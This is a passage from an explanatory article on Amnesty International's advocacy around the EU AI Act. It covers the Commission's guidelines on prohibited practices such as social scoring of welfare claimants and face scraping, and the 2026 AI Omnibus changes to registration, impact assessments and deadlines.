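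These controls overlap only partly with the AI Act's bans. A cyber-surveillance item must be specially designed for covert surveillance using data from information or telecommunications systems, as spyware is. Under the Commission's 2024 guidance for exporters, facial recognition can qualify if it can analyse stored video, depending on the product's design. A system that openly scores welfare claimants would not qualify. Even where the controls apply, a government decides on each sale separately and can approve it.

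The EU could ban the export of AI systems that it prohibits at home if its governments wanted to. Its Anti-Torture Regulation offers a model, since it already bans the export of equipment that has no practical use except torture or execution. Such a ban would suit social scoring better than facial recognition, which also has uses that the EU permits.

### Has the Act set a precedent abroad?

In April 2024 the coalition wrote that the EU had set "a worrying precedent regionally and globally" on national security. It cited as evidence the Council of Europe's convention on AI, whose negotiators had finished the text the month before. The convention also lets member countries exempt activities that protect their national security interests, but unlike the AI Act's exemption, it requires those activities to respect international law, including human rights.

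The EU probably influenced the convention. The Commission negotiated on the EU's behalf and wanted a treaty compatible with the AI Act. But the 27 EU governments also belong to the Council of Europe, and they had wanted an exemption of this kind for years. Vogiatzoglou traces almost the same wording to 2021, when the governments tried to put it into a proposed EU law on electronic privacy. The convention may therefore reflect what governments already wanted more than the effect of the Act. Other countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, also took part in the negotiations and had their own security services to protect.

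Laws outside Europe give mixed evidence for Amnesty's fear of a precedent. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI that is developed and used only for national defence or security. The wording resembles the EU's, but governments often exempt their security services from general laws, so the resemblance does not prove that South Korea copied it. The bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 bans live facial recognition in public, with exceptions for criminal investigations and missing people, much as the AI Act does. This is better support for Amnesty's fear, because a ban with a list of police exceptions is more distinctive than an exemption for national security.

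## What did Amnesty ask for during implementation, and what did it get?

In January 2025, a few weeks before the European Commission published its guidelines on the AI Act's prohibited practices, Amnesty International joined 20 other organisations and four academics in a statement asking it to interpret the bans broadly. The Commission granted much of what they wanted on social scoring and face databases, but little that would have restricted migration control. From November 2025, Amnesty was defending the Act against the Commission's proposed AI Omnibus. It failed to stop the proposal, but the final law kept two safeguards that Amnesty had defended.

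The signatories also complained that the Commission had held its consultation at short notice, had provided no draft to comment on, and in one question had asked only for examples of systems that should not count as AI. The consultation closed on 11 December 2024, before the statement came out, so any match between the guidelines and the signatories' requests may not be due to the statement.

### Which systems count as AI?

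The bans apply only to AI systems, so they do not cover programs outside the legal definition. The signatories feared that a developer could replace an AI model with fixed rules that did the same job and posed the same risks. They cited SyRI, a Dutch government tool for detecting welfare fraud, as an example of a harmful system that seemed simple. A court found SyRI unlawful in 2020.

The Commission answered in separate guidelines on the definition of an AI system, published in February 2025, and agreed only in part. The guidelines exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people, because these programs do not infer anything. They also exclude some very simple statistical tools, such as one that forecasts demand from an average. But they include expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored human knowledge. The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*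 (2026), later included "expert and knowledge-based systems" in its list of AI types for certification bodies.

The excluded programs could still harm welfare claimants. For example, an office might give claimants ten points for a recent stay abroad and five for a recent divorce, and investigate anyone with more than twelve. The social scoring ban might apply if software learned these points from past cases, but it would not apply if officials chose them, even though the same claimants would be investigated. Data protection and equality law would still apply to points chosen by officials.

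### Social scoring and Denmark's welfare algorithms

In November 2024, Amnesty published *Coded Injustice*, a report on Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish authority that pays out benefits. The authority used up to 60 algorithmic models to pick out claimants for fraud investigators. One model, Really Single, estimated whether people who claimed benefits as single had a partner, and treated unusual living arrangements as a warning sign. Amnesty argued that this could unfairly target couples who live apart because of a disability, or migrants who live with several generations of their family. Another model identified claimants with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

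Amnesty thought the social scoring ban might apply because the models classified people by their behaviour and characteristics and could expose them to intrusive investigations without good reason. The Danish authority disagreed. Amnesty asked the Commission to clarify in its guidelines which practices the ban covered.

Drawing on the Danish and Dutch cases, the January statement requested that "social behaviour" include things like unusual living arrangements, and that "personal characteristics" include proxies such as a postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity. The European Commission granted both requests in substance. It called social behaviour a broad term, and its list of personal characteristics includes address, family situation and household members.

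Two other points in the guidelines help claimants. Singling someone out for a fraud inspection counts as unfavourable treatment, even if the person loses no money. The ban can also still apply when a caseworker makes the final decision, if the score plays a sufficiently important part in it.

The Commission then gave examples of prohibited systems, several of them from welfare:

- A welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud in household allowances from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media.
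- A tax authority uses low income and dual nationality to label parents as suspected child benefit fraudsters, then stops their payments and demands money back. This closely resembles the Dutch scandal that Amnesty had documented.
- A public authority looks for fraud in student housing grants by considering applicants' internet connections, family status or education.
- A labour office decides who gets help finding work partly on the basis of marital status, chronic illness or addiction. Poland abandoned a similar system after it was found unconstitutional.

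The guidelines still don't settle the Danish case, because they allow agencies to estimate the risk of fraud from lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit. Living arrangements are relevant when a benefit is only for single people, so Udbetaling Danmark has an argument for Really Single. Treating foreign ties as a sign of dishonesty would be harder to defend, unless the benefit depended on living in Denmark. If a regulator investigated, the agency would have to show that its data was relevant and the treatment was proportionate.

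The Commission was less clear about migrants. Software that monitors people in refugee camps over time and rates their risk of absconding may be prohibited. But if authorities follow EU migration law, they can use data on how people behaved in a camp to decide on their resettlement or employment.

Welfare remained one of Amnesty's main examples. Its April 2026 explainer, *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights*, named Denmark, France, Sweden and the Netherlands as countries where fraud detection algorithms had disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, migrants, refugees and people on low incomes.

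### Crime prediction, face databases and emotions

The signatories wanted the ban on crime prediction based solely on profiling to cover predictions that a person would end up in a police database, as in the Dutch police system ProKid. The European Commission gave a similar example, in which police rate children's risk of future violence or theft partly from the ratings of their siblings and friends, then register and monitor the children. It considered such a system likely to be prohibited. It also warned that police could not avoid the ban by adding a token fact to a profile, since any additional evidence must be "real, substantial and meaningful".

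The signatories had less success with migration. They wanted the ban to cover predictions of behaviour with administrative as well as criminal consequences, and to stop the risk assessments in ETIAS, the EU's screening system for visa-free travellers. The Commission limited the ban to criminal offences, as the wording of the Act requires, and did not mention ETIAS in its explanation of the ban.

On face scraping, the signatories worried that a draft definition of a facial image database might let face-search companies such as Clearview AI and PimEyes claim that they had no such database because they stored only web addresses or biographical details. The Commission kept a definition but made it wide enough to answer most of this concern. A database can be temporary or decentralised, and it only has to be usable for facial recognition. One example of a prohibited system collects faces from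 social media and converts them into mathematical representations for later searches, as Clearview's does.

Two gaps remain. The Commission treats a tool that takes one photograph and searches the internet for matches as targeted scraping, which is legal under the AI Act. PimEyes could try to rely on this, although a company that has indexed millions of faces in advance looks more like the prohibited example. The signatories had wanted every scraped face to have a link to a crime, but the Commission did not require one for targeted searches. The ban also does not cover databases built before February 2025 unless their owners use AI to add more faces by untargeted scraping, though data protection law still applies to those databases.

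The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education has an exception for medical or safety reasons, and the signatories feared that companies would sell "aggression detection" as a safety tool. The Commission read the exception narrowly, limiting medical use to certified medical devices and safety use to protecting life and health, which excludes preventing theft. Employers may not use emotion recognition to monitor staff for burnout. A stadium may still use software that looks for aggressive people in the crowd, even if it also picks up the emotions of security guards, provided that the operator tries to avoid screening the guards and the system does not disadvantage them. The signatories won a stricter rule for offices and schools, but aggression detection remains legal in many public places.

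The Commission also rejected the signatories' argument that only law enforcement could use an exception to the ban on biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their bodily features to infer, for example, their race or religion. The exception covers labelling or filtering lawfully acquired images, and the Commission made it available to others too.

Amnesty won one clear point on facial recognition. It had feared that police could put up posters and then claim that everyone who walked past was actively involved in being identified, so that the ban did not apply. The Commission accepted that a notice is not enough, but it rejected Amnesty's requests for a 24-hour rule and for extending the bans to exports.

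### The fight over the AI Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus as part of a wider package that would also change data protection law. The Commission presented it as a way to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and reduce the burden of regulation. Damini Satija, programme director at Amnesty Tech, replied in an Amnesty International statement that the package would make it harder to detect and challenge automated decisions about benefits, jobs and education. Satija wanted the EU to strengthen and enforce existing safeguards, and accused it of "conceding to the profit-centric motives of tech behemoths".

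In spring 2026, as Parliament and the Council prepared to negotiate the final text, Amnesty and 39 other organisations asked them to reject the AI Omnibus altogether. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, they argued that the Commission had gone far beyond technical changes without an impact assessment or adequate public consultation. They also said Parliament's plans for AI in regulated products would weaken protection in medical AI.

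Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

#### Registering systems that escape the high-risk rules

One of Amnesty's main objections was to Article 6(3), which lets providers exempt their own systems from the high-risk duties. Amnesty had already opposed this filter in 2023. A system qualifies for the exemption only if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

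A company might sell two programs to universities. One sorts applications into folders by subject, so the company can reasonably say that it performs a narrow procedural task. The other ranks applicants by their chances of success, which is profiling, so the company would be wrong to exempt it. But the company makes that decision itself, and no regulator has to approve the decision before the program goes on sale.

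The original Act therefore required the company to record its assessment and enter the exempted program in the public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration and keeping only the internal record. Regulators could still ask for the record, but EDRi pointed out in the nine organisations' June 2026 paper that they might not know which companies to ask. A public entry would also let a journalist or a student group notice that a program used to rank applicants had been declared harmless.

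Registration survived because Parliament and the Council had both restored it before the final negotiations. The organisations had pushed hard for this, but the two institutions may have had their own reasons. The final law removes two items from the entry, the summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of member states where it has been on sale. In the public section, a provider must still say what the system is for and which condition of Article 6(3) it relies on. The university program would appear as, for example, a preparatory tool, without an explanation that anyone could check.

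Amnesty went too far when it said in its April explainer that the Commission's plan would give companies "free rein" to decide how risky their systems were. Companies would still have had to record their assessment, and a regulator could have overruled it. Amnesty was right that outsiders would have found a company's decision much harder to challenge.

There is no working register yet. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would probably not open the database until the second half of 2027. The AI Omnibus also left the timetable unclear. It postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, but not the part of the Act that contains the duty to register them. Read literally, the Act has required companies to register since August 2026, even though the database does not exist and the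 definitions do not yet apply.

#### Impact assessments

The AI Omnibus kept the fundamental rights impact assessment, which EDRi said industry had wanted to remove or replace. Deployers may now refer to, or copy from, the data protection assessment they often have to make anyway, which saves work where the two overlap. But a welfare office's data protection assessment might show that its records are accurate and secure without covering whether families can pay the rent while investigators withhold their benefits.

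The nine organisations accepted cross-references in principle but feared that deployers would use them to skip the wider assessment. The law does not allow this, since a deployer can rely on the data protection assessment only for duties which that assessment already meets. How well the rule works will depend partly on a questionnaire that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, must produce.

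#### The delay and older systems

The organisations could not stop the delay to the high-risk duties. Its effect depends on when a system first came into use, because the Act treats systems from before the start date more leniently:

| System | Must comply under the original Act | Must comply under the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| New stand-alone system, such as one for hiring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
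| New system built into a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older system | Only after a significant design change | Only after a significant design change |

The later start dates mean that more systems now count as older, even though the last two rows look unchanged. A welfare algorithm introduced in early 2027 would have had to comply immediately under the original Act, but now has until August 2030. The Danish models that Amnesty studied already had until 2030, if they count as high-risk.

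For private companies, the exemption also covers new copies of an older system. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring program before December 2027 can keep selling the program to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. EDRi and its partners warned that this gave companies a reason to release products before the deadline. Frequent updates may limit the advantage.

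In the preamble to the new law, the EU justified the delay mainly by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their regulators. Standards turn general requirements, such as accuracy or human oversight, into specific tests, and a company that passes them can presume that it complies with the law. Without the standards, companies would have had to work out their own tests, at greater cost and with less certainty that regulators would accept the results.

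Amnesty and its partners did not deny that standards were late. They argued that the Commission should have provided guidance, money for regulators and practical tools instead of reopening the law, and that people would meanwhile face high-risk systems without the law's full protection. This argument was stronger in 2025 than in June 2026, when the duties were due to apply in less than two months and more money could not have produced the missing standards in time.

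The delay also covers duties that depend much less on technical standards, such as telling people that AI helped to make a decision about them or assessing how a system will affect their rights. The objection to delaying these duties is harder to answer, because the EU could have let some of them start on time, at least for public authorities. In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC also called the delay the most consequential change, although it welcomed the protections that remained.

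#### The new bans

The AI Omnibus's bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material have applied since 2 December 2026. The first covers only realistic images of identifiable people. A provider breaks either ban if it sells a system that is intended to make the material, or one that can easily and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks either ban only by trying to make the material.

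Amnesty and the other groups behind EDRi's June paper agreed that these harms were severe but warned that the ban on sexual images could be too broad. They feared that it could affect consensual adult content, sex workers and security research, and that companies might block lawful material to be safe. The final text addresses some of this by exempting images made with explicit consent and systems with adequate safeguards, but companies afraid of fines could still block lawful material.

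The organisations also objected to the procedure, because the Act already provides for a yearly review of the prohibited practices in which the Commission could have consulted the people most affected. They accused legislators of a "selective recognition of harms" for adding these bans while leaving emotion recognition in policing and migration legal. The June paper appears to be Amnesty's latest detailed position on the AI Omnibus.
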